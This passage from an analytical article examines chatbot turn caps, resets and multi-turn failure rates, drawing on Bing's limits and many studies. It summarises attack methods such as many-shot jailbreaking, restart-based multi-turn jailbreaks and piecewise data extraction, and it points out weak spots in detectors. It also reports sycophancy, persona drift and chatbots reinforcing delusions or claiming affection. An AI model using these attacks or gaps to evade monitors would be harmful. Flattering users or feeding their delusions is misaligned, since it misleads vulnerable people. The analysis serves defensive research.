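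To enforce a daily cap, the company has to recognize the same person when they come back. One person with five accounts can run 50 full sessions in a day. In its April 2023 document, Microsoft wrote that requiring people to sign in "discourages abuse" and helped it act against those who broke its rules. The next month it let people use Bing Chat without an account, but OnMSFT's *Microsoft bumps Bing Chat's character limit to 4,000* reported that they were limited to five turns per session. A session cap is easy to enforce on anonymous users because the product only has to count turns within one conversation. Anonymous access does weaken the daily cap, which is the limit that matters most against restarts.

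Users of an uncapped chatbot can also abandon a chat and open another, so a cap gives an attacker no extra attempts and only rules out long ones. How much this hinders the attacker again depends on $h(t)$. The cap takes away their best method if an attack works better the longer it goes on, but it doesn't hinder them if the attack works just as well in five turns.

Real attempts are not independent, and some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of all requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5%, but ten attempts at a randomly chosen request have only a 33% chance of at least one success, because repetition doesn't help with the half that never succeed. Data on real attacks are consistent with requests varying in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fitted power laws to repeated jailbreak attempts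 on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, with one small Llama model as an exception. Under a power law, the success rate approaches 100% more slowly than it would if every attempt had the same odds. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the simple formula predicts.

### Why raw failure rates mislead

Long sessions would go wrong more often than short ones even if length had no effect on the model, because they have more turns. If each turn has a constant 0.1% chance of failure, a session of five turns fails about 0.5% of the time and one of 50 turns about 4.9%. A company might cite the higher failure rate of long sessions to justify a cap, but that rate alone doesn't show that length affects the model.

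Dividing failures by turns corrects for this, but not for the fact that people who hold long sessions differ from everyone else. Suppose 90% of sessions belong to ordinary users, who stop after three turns and face a constant 0.01% risk of failure per turn. The other 10% belong to people who are trying to provoke the chatbot, who continue for 30 turns at a constant 1% risk. In the company's logs, the risk per turn would be about 0.11% for the first three turns and 1% from the fourth turn on. Conversations would appear to become nine times more dangerous after turn 3, even though the risk stayed constant within each one. A three-turn cap would just make the provokers start more sessions. Microsoft's observation that trouble began at 15 or more questions could have the same explanation, since some of its early testers were trying to break the chatbot.

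Selection can also hide a real rise in risk. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) discusses released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each person's risk might still be constant. If some are "reformed" and others "incorrigible", the second group tends to reoffend early and drop out of the count, leaving a growing share of reformed people. The conversations most likely to go wrong may likewise do so early. Those still running at turn 30 would then look safe, even if the risk in each was slowly rising.

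This may explain a puzzling result from Li and colleagues. They took questions that nine models had answered correctly, then sent up to eight follow-ups that tried to talk the model out of its answer. Models were much more likely to give in when there was a sudden change between one user message and the next, but less likely to when the total change over the conversation was large. Li and colleagues concluded that models adapt to gradual change.

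A simpler explanation is that total change keeps growing for as long as a conversation lasts, so conversations that take longer to fail accumulate more of it. Li and colleagues argue that the result is not a statistical artifact because a different kind of survival model also produced it, but that model used summary figures for each conversation, which may have the same flaw. They also report that the quarter of conversations with the most total change typically failed after 4.2 rounds, compared with 7.8 or more for low-risk ones, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

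### Limiting turns and limiting text

A turn cap doesn't limit the length of each message. Bing limited that separately, and raised the limit from 2,000 to 4,000 characters in May 2023 (Neowin, *Microsoft Bing Chat increases its message character limits from 2000 to 4000*). By July, according to *Microsoft rolls Bing Chat out to a wider audience* (Morris, 2023), people using Chrome or Safari had 2,000 characters per message and five turns, while those using Microsoft's Edge browser had 4,000 characters and 30 turns. A user could therefore type at most 10,000 characters per session in Chrome or Safari and 120,000 in Edge, a twelvefold difference, although the turn caps alone differed only sixfold.

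The amount of text can matter even within a single turn. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that fills one prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the question the attacker wants answered. A turn counter would record the whole prompt as one turn. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, five dialogues had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens.

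For $n$ sample dialogues, the researchers found that

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply})]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K.$$

The left side gets smaller as a harmful reply becomes more likely. $C$ reflects the model's initial resistance, $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the examples reduce it, and $K$ is the level at which the effect stops growing. Safety training raised the initial resistance but left $\alpha$ about the same, so an attacker needed more examples but could still succeed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later found the same kind of power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

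This curve is better evidence about what happens after a first failure than about $h(t)$. By definition, $h(t)$ applies to conversations in which nothing has gone wrong yet, but the attacker's prompt is already full of bad replies, and a bad reply in the transcript makes another more likely.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research, says the "simplest way" to prevent the attack entirely would be to shorten the context window, but that the company would prefer a solution that let users keep the benefits of long inputs. The full paper calls the restriction undesirable for the same reason. In one test with 205 sample dialogues, adding a written warning before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals only cut it to 54%.

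Placement may partly explain the difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, put a single example of a refusal after the attacker's question. They found that this substantially reduced the success of many-shot jailbreak attacks without shortening the input.

The basic attack needed direct access to the model through a developer interface because, as Anil and colleagues noted, apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert a false chat history. A Bing user could have pasted invented dialogues into an ordinary message, but Bing's 4,000-character limit allowed only about 1,000 tokens. That limit was probably a better defense against this attack than the turn cap.

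### Measuring the risk per turn

The basic estimate of $h(t)$ is the share of sessions that fail at turn $t$, among those that reach it without a failure. Sessions that end safely count only through their last turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) used this method on ten-turn dialogues with models that handle both images and text. It scored every reply for safety from −3 to 3 and counted the first score below 2 as the failure. In some test sets, fewer than half of the dialogues with the untrained base model were still safe by the end.

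The method assumes that people who left early were at no more risk than those who stayed. That is doubtful in ordinary chats, where a user may well leave because the chatbot is becoming unpleasant. A company could avoid the problem by copying real conversations at turn 5, 15 or 30 and sending the same next message twice, once with the full history and once after a reset. Only the history would differ, so it would account for any difference in failures. The message would have to make sense on its own, which rules out follow-ups such as "why?"

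Measuring rare failures takes a lot of data. In the illustrative case of rising risk, $h$ is 0.05% at turn 5 and 0.15% at turn 15. With 10,000 conversations at each point, a company would expect about five failures at turn 5 and 15 at turn 15, which is barely enough to tell the two rates apart. Microsoft already had simulated users, which make samples of that size practical.

Copied conversations can't show how people respond to a cap. To measure that, a company would have to randomly assign users different caps and count failures per person over the same number of days or turns. Comparing only the sessions still running at turn 10 would reintroduce the selection problem, and *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* warns that this happens even in randomized medical trials. The company would also need the failure rate on the first turn after a reset, with persistent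 memory on and off, to check whether the risk returns to its starting level. Recording tokens as well as turns would show which of the two to limit.

With good risk estimates, a product could end a session when the predicted risk got too high instead of at a fixed turn. Li and colleagues tested such a monitor on 140 recorded conversations. Of the conversations that failed, it flagged 76% before the failure, typically two turns ahead. It also flagged 19% of those that didn't fail. But most of these conversations failed, because every follow-up was an attack. If only 1% of ordinary chats went wrong, the same accuracy would mean about 25 false alarms for every correct one, and a product that ended a chat at each alert would interrupt nearly a fifth of the harmless ones.

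## Experiments on drift in ordinary long conversations

The most direct test of a turn cap is to compare a chatbot's replies to the same message with and without a long history, but few researchers have done this. Most have had a second model play a cooperative user and tracked how the chatbot's replies changed over a few turns, rarely more than 15. They usually measure whether the chatbot solves its task or follows its instructions. Fewer studies look at unsafe replies, and none of the studies described here used the model that ran Bing Chat in February 2023.

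### Fading instructions

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other for eight turns. One copy might be told to always reply in French, while the other, playing the user, was told to be joyful. The researchers then went back to each turn, replaced the user's message with a test question, and had a short program score the answer from 0 to 1, for example by how likely it was to be French.

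Across 200 such conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted as well.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model gave less attention to the system prompt as a conversation went on. When a chatbot generates a token, it gives a weight to every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. If the model spread its attention evenly, the system prompt's share would shrink a little with every new token. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the share instead stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. The researchers argue that the user's messages cause these drops because their text is unlike anything the model would have generated from its own prompt.

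The published plot of this effect covers one of the model's many attention components in 12 conversations. It shows that attention and obedience declined together, but not that one caused the other.

The researchers tried to reduce the drift by raising the system prompt's share of the model's attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. If the prompt had 10% of the attention, $k = 0.5$ would give it about 32%. Both this and repeating the system prompt before the user's messages kept the model closer to its instructions. Repetition worked better than the extra attention late in the conversation but worse early on. Both methods lowered scores on a general-knowledge test when the researchers applied them more strongly.

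If fading attention to the instructions causes the drift, repeating them is an alternative to a reset. Repetition puts the instructions back near the end of the input without deleting any of the conversation.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Accuracy can fall much sooner than the eighth turn. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks that normally fit in one message, such as writing a function or solving a word problem, and split each into pieces. A problem about making snowballs became five messages: the question, the occasion, the number made per hour, the target, and how fast they melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole task at once.

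Splitting the tasks removed little information. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance. The models also lost little ability in the multi-turn conversations. Their scores in the best 10% of runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled.

Laban and colleagues also varied the number of pieces from one to eight for 31 of the tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Performance had already dropped with two pieces, and dividing a task further made little difference. They propose that models answer too early, fill in the missing details with guesses, and then build on that first answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, similarly attribute the drop to models misunderstanding what the user wants, not to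 a lack of ability. A translation task supports both explanations. GPT-4o did no worse when it received a document two sentences at a time, since it could translate each part without guessing at the rest.

Newer models still have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest loss, 0.193 for GPT-4o, and 0.224 for the small open model Qwen3-14B, the largest. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, a 2026 study of chatbots that look up documents, found the same kind of loss in most systems, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

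*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored models' answers at each turn in threads of real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, then leveled off. GPT-4o's scores followed a similar pattern, while a Llama model's fell at every turn, reaching 38.8 on the sixth question. Follow-up questions may simply be harder to answer. Also, only 40 of the 238 threads had a sixth question, so the scores for that question come from an unusual group of patients.

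Coding experiments come closest to showing a steady decline. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), a user changed the requirements over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of the 542 programs lost some behavior that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. But each new requirement is another chance to break something, so the decline may not be due to the chat's length.

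### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, challenge the idea that a model moves further from its goal with every turn. They measured drift as the divergence between two models' predictions for the next word:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t).$$

Here $q_t$ is the set of probabilities the tested model gives to possible next words in turn $t$, and $p_t$ is the corresponding set from GPT-4.1, the standard for comparison. $D_t$ is zero if the two models' predictions are identical and increases the more they differ.

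In simulated shopping and flight-booking conversations, two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen 2 7B diverged from GPT-4.1 about as much in late turns as in early ones. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered their average divergence by 6 to 12%. It also raised by 16 to 27% the scores a judge model gave them for sticking to the goal. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, rose from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5. The tested models played the customer, so these results apply only indirectly to chatbot behavior.

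Another test asked models to rewrite a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made requests that conflicted with them, such as adding a personal anecdote to a formal text. To find the level at which drift settles, the researchers fitted the line

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t,$$

which gives a level of $-a/b$. They interpret a negative $b$ as a restoring force that pulls a drifting model back.

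That interpretation goes too far. Random variation around a constant average also produces a slope of about −1, because a lower value will probably follow an unusually high one. The fitted slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders were −0.96 and −1.05. The experiment is decent evidence that divergence didn't keep growing over eight turns, but not that anything was correcting it.

The evidence for reminders is also less consistent here than Dongre and colleagues suggest. With reminders, the fitted level fell for GPT-4.1 but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope with reminders was −2.4, which, taken literally, would mean ever wider swings and no stable level.

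### The subject of the conversation

In the experiment closest to the Bing case, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured the chatbot's persona. They had three open models play 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text. They then found the direction in these activations that separates a model's ordinary replies from the average of the characters. A reply's position along this "Assistant Axis" measures how close the model is to its usual persona.

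The researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models moved only slightly during coding and writing help, staying within the normal range, but drifted well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models did this, whichever model played the user. Kevin Roose's questions about Bing's inner desires, and the emotional exchange that followed, resemble the two subjects that caused the most drift.

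The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A reset may therefore do little if the user's next message expresses as much distress as the last one. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, since it affects what the user writes next.

Drifting from the usual persona makes harm more likely, though it isn't harmful in itself. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a character to play in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model went along with the harmful question (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). This effect appeared within two turns, which fits the Copilot failures of February 2024, when a single message could set off a threatening persona.

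The model can also recover from drift without a reset. In one case study, Qwen 3 32B began by playing a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations had returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a safety problem when the user is wrong about something important. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that 6.99% of replies to medical questions were sycophantic in multi-turn conversations, compared with 2.53% in single-turn ones. The multi-turn rate varied from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, so sycophancy depended more on the model than on whether the conversation had one turn or several.

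In the five-turn conversations of *FIGS* (2026), only 6% of the sycophantic failures that the judge model cited were in the first reply, and 57 to 63% were in the last two. An even spread would put 20% in each reply. Length alone may not explain the increase, because the simulated users applied more pressure and flattery as the conversation went on. The judge model also quoted the clearest example from each conversation, which favors later replies if failures get worse over time.

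*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested the effects of conversation length and content separately. Adding 32,000 tokens of technical conversation (equivalent to 64 turns at 500 tokens each) lowered the rate at which 14 models wrongly agreed with the user by an average of 1.45 percentage points. Compared with technical conversation, conversation that revealed the user's personality and views raised wrongful agreement in 13 of the 14 models, by as much as 10.5 points. The study tested only one length, so a longer technical conversation might still increase wrongful agreement.

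In the same experiment, starting a fresh chat with a stored profile of the user raised wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21 points. This suggests that resets are less effective in products with persistent memory.

Other results also suggest that content matters more than length. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Prasad ran 80,433 trials on six models and found that conversation length reliably affected sycophancy only in the smaller models. It mattered considerably more whether the earlier conversation contained agreement or correction. The same review describes a study by Jain and colleagues in which models agreed more with 38 real users as context about them accumulated.

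### Delusions and distress

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) offers some evidence on what happens when a conversation reinforces a false belief. It fitted a statistical model to real chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking, and estimated how strongly each side's messages affected later ones and how quickly that influence faded. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's earlier replies had a lasting effect on its later ones, and this was the largest influence over a whole conversation.

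That is the best argument for a reset in any of the studies of real users. But the chatbot's influence on the person lasted longer than the person's influence on the chatbot, and a reset doesn't undo the effect on the person. The data are observational and come only from people who had already run into trouble, so they can't show how often this happens in ordinary long chats.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations were about twice as long when the chatbot claimed affection for the user or misrepresented its sentience. Such claims may keep people talking, but longer conversations also have more chances to contain them. Many of these users worried about someone erasing a chatbot they believed to be conscious, so a forced reset could distress the people it is meant to protect.

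*DelusionEval* (2026) had current models continue 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and the models still produced the kinds of replies associated with such spirals. These conversations had already gone wrong, so the test measures whether a model continues a spiral, not how many turns it takes to start one.

Simulations could answer that question, but they tend to put the most dangerous material at the end. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), for example, 30 simulated people become more distressed over 16 turns, and the phase involving harm is always the last four. If a chatbot does worse at turn 15 than at turn 5 in such a design, the cause could be either the greater distress or the number of turns.

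### Remedies compared

The table lists the main remedies researchers have tested. The studies measure effects on different scales, so effect sizes can be compared only within the same study.

| Remedy | Study | Effect | History that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset, with nothing restated | Huang and colleagues | Worse than the full history for all four models | None |
| New chat with the whole task restated | Laban and colleagues | GPT-4o scores 90.9, up from 59.1 | What the user restates |
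| Task restated at the end of the old chat | Laban and colleagues | GPT-4o scores 76.6, up from 59.1 | Everything |
| Task so far restated at every turn | Laban and colleagues | GPT-4o scores 65.3, up from 59.1 | Everything |
| Truncation to the latest exchange | Huang and colleagues | Quality similar to the full history for three of four models | One turn |
| One-sentence summaries of past replies | Huang and colleagues | Quality similar or better for three of four models | User messages and the gist of the replies |
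| Past replies replaced with "Acknowledged" | Li and colleagues, 2026 | Average score rises from 0.550 to 0.577 | User messages |
| Reminder of the goal at turns 4 and 7 | Dongre and colleagues | 6 to 12% less divergence | Everything |
| Steering inside the model | Lu and colleagues | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to role-play prompts | Everything |

Starting a new chat with the whole task is the most effective way to restore accuracy. This recovered about 94% of the points that GPT-4o lost when it received the task in pieces, while restating the task at the end of the old chat recovered only about half. The last message contained all the information in both cases, so the old conversation probably lowered the model's accuracy. This is the clearest evidence in favor of resets, though it covers only new chats that begin with the whole task.

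In the experiment, the new message contained every detail. Laban and colleagues suggest that users ask the chatbot to summarize what they have told it, then take the summary to a new chat. But the model may leave details out, as Wang and colleagues found with restrictions such as not deleting emails. Bing's forced reset provided no summary, so users had to reconstruct the task themselves.

Huang and colleagues tested models on 350 real chats of five to ten turns and found that replacing each past reply with a one-sentence summary often improved the answers, because the models were less likely to repeat themselves. But another model judged the answers, and the researchers had removed conversations that a classifier flagged as toxic, so the results concern helpfulness and not safety.

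Deleting a chatbot's past replies indiscriminately can make successful conversations fail. In a 2026 study, Li and colleagues replaced past replies with "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 51% of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail. Because most conversations had originally succeeded, those percentages amounted to 303 fixed and 195 made to fail. Results improved on choosing software functions but got worse on writing code. Padding the replacement text to the original length made no difference, so the improvement did not come from shortening the conversation.

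The team also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome. Harmful replies appeared in no useful pattern, and a reply's distance from the final message was almost unrelated to its effect. This is evidence against relying on truncation, which always removes the oldest text. Some of the variation was due to chance, since repeat runs of selected replacements gave the same kind of result only 72% of the time.

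*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that a model's past replies can also protect the user, because good replies sometimes restate a safety or compliance requirement that the user mentioned only in passing. Removing those replies loses this benefit. In another test, however, the model's own intermediate replies were the main source of error, and keeping only the user's messages preserved nearly all the benefit of a good history.

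Steering avoids this tradeoff by leaving the transcript alone. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and corrected the model's activations whenever they fell below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation at one layer, $v$ is the direction of the axis, and $\tau$ is the minimum. If the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ is above $\tau$, nothing changes. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise the projection to $\tau$. The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and scores on four tests of general ability did not fall.

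The 60% reduction comes from prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, not from long chats. For long chats there are only a few case studies. In one, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with steering, Qwen responded more cautiously and did not endorse the delusion. In another, steering led Llama to recognize signs of suicidal distress that it had missed. The results are promising, but they cover only a handful of conversations and models well behind the best of 2026.

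A product can also wait to intervene until a conversation shows signs of trouble. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over repeated exchanges and that adjusting the chatbot's replies to the state of the conversation reduced it.

### Five, 15 or 30 turns

None of these curves has a natural threshold at 5, 15 or 30 turns. When a task is given in pieces over several turns, most of the accuracy loss occurs by the second turn, so even a five-turn cap comes too late to prevent most of it. Models from 2023 gradually followed their system prompts less closely over eight turns, with no sudden change reported at the fifth. In the tests by Dongre and colleagues, divergence was about as high early in the conversation as later.

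For safety, the right limit would depend on the subject. In *The Assistant Axis*, models stayed near their usual persona through fifteen turns of coding help but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations of the same length. A five-turn cap would have cut both kinds short. In technical conversations, 32,000 tokens did not make models more sycophantic, and that is far more text than most 30-turn chats contained in 2023.

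Evidence on longer conversations is scarce. *SPINE* (2026), which tests sycophancy under pressure over up to 25 turns, notes that most earlier tests were much shorter. That leaves little basis for choosing between a cap of 20 turns and one of 30, the last two limits Microsoft set as it raised the cap.

These experiments don't refute Microsoft's observation that Bing's trouble began at around 15 questions. Bing's model may have had its own fault, such as the confusion over who had said what, which got worse at about that length. If so, the threshold applied only to that version of Bing, and Microsoft would have needed to measure it again after each change to the model.

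## Tests of limits against deliberate attackers

The experiments on drift mostly used cooperative users, but someone who wants a forbidden answer can plan around a cap, start over, and change approach after each refusal. The best test would impose a cap on both attackers and ordinary users, then measure how many harmful answers it prevented and how much less useful it made the chatbot. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies limit an attacker's total number of messages or delete history from an attack conversation, but they don't measure what ordinary users would lose.

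### Limiting the attacker's messages

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five automated attack methods against four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, using 159 harmful requests. Each method could at first send up to 50 messages per request. The researchers then allowed only ten, with at most three retries per turn and no starting over. The attacks' average success rate across all methods and models fell from 72.6% to 57.4%.

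Three of the methods lost between 12 and 36 percentage points on every model, while the other two barely changed. Those three rely most on backing up, switching approach or starting over after a failure, so the limit probably hurt them by preventing second attempts. A ten-turn session cap would probably achieve less than this limit did, because the attacker could open a new chat and try again.

These success rates are also rough, because they depended more on the choice of judge than on the message limit. When the researchers counted an attack as successful only if three automated judges agreed, the average under the ten-message limit fell from 57% to 33%.

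### How soon attacks succeed

A cap can only stop an attack that needs more turns than the cap allows. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) generated attack conversations to test a detector. Their 149 successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, took an average of 3.13 turns, with a median of three and a maximum of seven. At least half would have fit within Bing's first cap of five turns, and all would have fit within the ten-turn cap of March 2023. The true average may be higher, because another 51 runs crashed when the attacking model's input exceeded a token limit, which is more likely in a long conversation.

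Stronger attackers don't seem to need many turns either. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) gave several attacking models ten turns, and all but one reached their highest harm score before the tenth.

*SafeDialBench* (2025) reports the result most favorable to a short cap. Safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns of an attack and then dropped sharply. A five-turn cap would have ended those conversations at about the time the drop began. But attackers usually save their most harmful requests for late in the conversation, so the turn number may not be the only cause of the drop.

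It is also unclear how much an attacker gains from a conversation compared with simply trying again, and a session cap can take away only that gain. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 86% of the time within five turns, but only 35% of the time in a single turn. Five turns also give the attacker five chances, however. If each chance were independent, five separate single-turn attempts would succeed

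$$1-0.65^5\approx 88\%$$

of the time, slightly more than the conversation did. Because some requests are harder than others, the real figure for separate attempts would probably be lower, so the conversation may have helped somewhat. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) makes a similar point: if an attacker who can succeed at any of $N$ turns does worse than one who makes $N$ single-turn attempts, the conversation is the weaker method. For this reason it scores only the last turn of each conversation, which gives every attacker one chance.

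*MultiBreak* (2026) counted only one attempt for each method and still found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts, by a margin that grew from two turns to six. This suggests that conversation helps attackers. But the benchmark groups requests by how many turns a successful attack took, and a request that took six turns is probably harder to get answered in one. The margin could therefore grow even if the extra turns didn't make attacks more effective.

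### Deleting the history

There is fairly direct evidence that the earlier conversation helps some attacks. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) describes a test that changed the conversation history but kept the final request the same. Models complied less often when the researchers truncated the history, shuffled it, or inserted a refusal. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers a possible explanation. By the end of a gradual attack, the model's internal representation of a harmful reply was closer to its representations of harmless text than to those of harmful text.

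Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared deleting the history with telling the model to ignore it. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the researcher then tried various ways of undoing the effect. The remaining influence was

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w)-p_{\text{clean}}(w),$$

where $w$ is the wrong answer, $p_{\text{after}}$ is the probability the model gives it after the attempted repair, and $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the probability it gives without any pressure. The experiment covered seven open models and two sets of 500 questions, for 14 combinations.

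Deleting the whole history restored normal behavior in all 14 combinations. Telling the model to ignore the pressure, or having the user retract it, restored normal behavior in only two or three. On the harder question set, even after an instruction to reset, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer a probability 66 percentage points higher than normal. A neutral summary of the conversation worked in 11 of the 14 combinations, which is encouraging for compaction.

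Deletion was almost certain to work perfectly, because it left the model with nearly the same input as in the comparison without pressure. The results for partial truncation are more informative. In five combinations where the pressure had a strong effect, removing more of it helped, but the model returned to normal only after every turn containing pressure was gone. A sliding window would therefore leave some influence until the last of those turns dropped out. Shnaidman measured factual errors, so the results apply to harmful answers only by analogy.

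A reset can also limit the damage after an attack succeeds. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models that had answered a second question after an initial success were very likely to keep answering through the fifth turn. If a reset erased the history, the attacker would have to get past the model's safeguards again. They might not have to repeat every earlier query, though. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found that about half of the earlier queries were enough, on average, to recover an attack's later progress.

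Some of what an attacker builds up can survive a reset, for example in persistent memory. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), a study of agents that store memories and skills, concludes that resetting the session alone can't remove the risk if harmful stored content remains.

The attacker's own notes survive too. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, consider someone trying to extract confidential company data piece by piece. If a secret contains $H$ bits of information and each answer reveals at most $b$ bits, the attacker needs at least

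$$T \ge \frac{H}{b}$$

answers. In their example, the secret is a random nine-digit code, which contains about 30 bits. At one bit per answer, that means at least 30 turns, or six of Bing's original five-turn sessions. The resets between sessions don't help because the attacker remembers the answers. Bing's daily cap of 50 turns would have allowed all six sessions in one day, whereas a daily cap of ten would have spread them over three.

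### Forgetting and detection

For highly sensitive conversations, Balashov and colleagues suggest making the context expire after a few turns, so that an attacker would have to start over to continue and might be detected. They did not test this idea, and they acknowledge that defenders "benefit from long memory" when looking for slow attacks.

A safety system needs this evidence because each message in a slow attack can look harmless. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a defense that carries a risk score forward. It rates each new message from 1 to 5, then adds any warning from the previous turn about the conversation as a whole or the chatbot's last reply. In simplified form, the score at turn $i$ is

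$$F_i=R_i+\left(1-\frac{R_i-1}{4}\right)W_{i-1},$$

where $R_i$ is the rating of the new message and $W_{i-1}$ is the strength of the earlier warnings. If the new message looks harmless ($R_i=1$), the warnings count in full. If it is plainly dangerous ($R_i=5$), they don't count at all, because the message is reason enough to refuse. A penalty applies if the score keeps rising over several turns.

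On two small open models, this defense reduced the success rate of two automated attack methods from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. More than 70% of the attacks could not be detected until the second turn or later. Two older defenses that judged each turn separately let through 17.5–86.2% of attacks by the more difficult method.

Wrongful refusals increased modestly in the tests. On a set of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, the rate rose from 9.6 to 12.4% for one model and from 16.0 to 18.8% for the other. But once the system refuses a message, it refuses everything else in that conversation. A user it flags by mistake has to start a new chat, which an attacker can also do.

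More text doesn't always make a detector more accurate. Sheta and colleagues tested a detector that compares a model's internal response to the user's messages with its response to known harmful requests. With Llama 3.1 8B and real harmless chats for comparison, the detector worked best when it scored one message at a time, because harmless messages diluted the signal from a suspicious one. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it worked best on the full history, though it performed little better than chance.

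One way to avoid the dilution is to score turns separately and then combine the scores. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) rejects averaging because an average can never exceed the highest turn score, however many turns are suspicious. Its method starts from the highest score and adds to it when suspicious signs persist or are of several kinds. In a test on 10,654 conversations, the method caught 90.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 13 false alarms for each attack it caught.

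Some detectors also drop older messages to save computing time. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 turns, and at most 256 tokens of each. In a test on 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of attacks, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were attacks. At the end of a 30-turn session, however, it would have no access to the first 18 turns.

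An alternative is to select earlier content by relevance. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs*, link each query to related people, things and ideas in earlier queries. When this record gets too large, their system drops the parts least relevant to the conversation's main content. It can therefore keep an important early message that a fixed window would lose, if it recognizes the message as relevant.

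### Separate histories for the model and the monitor

A company can clear the text the model reads without clearing the record its safety system keeps. The detection method in *SafeDream* (2026) shows why this matters. It keeps a running total of suspicion,

$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+\Lambda_t-\kappa),$$

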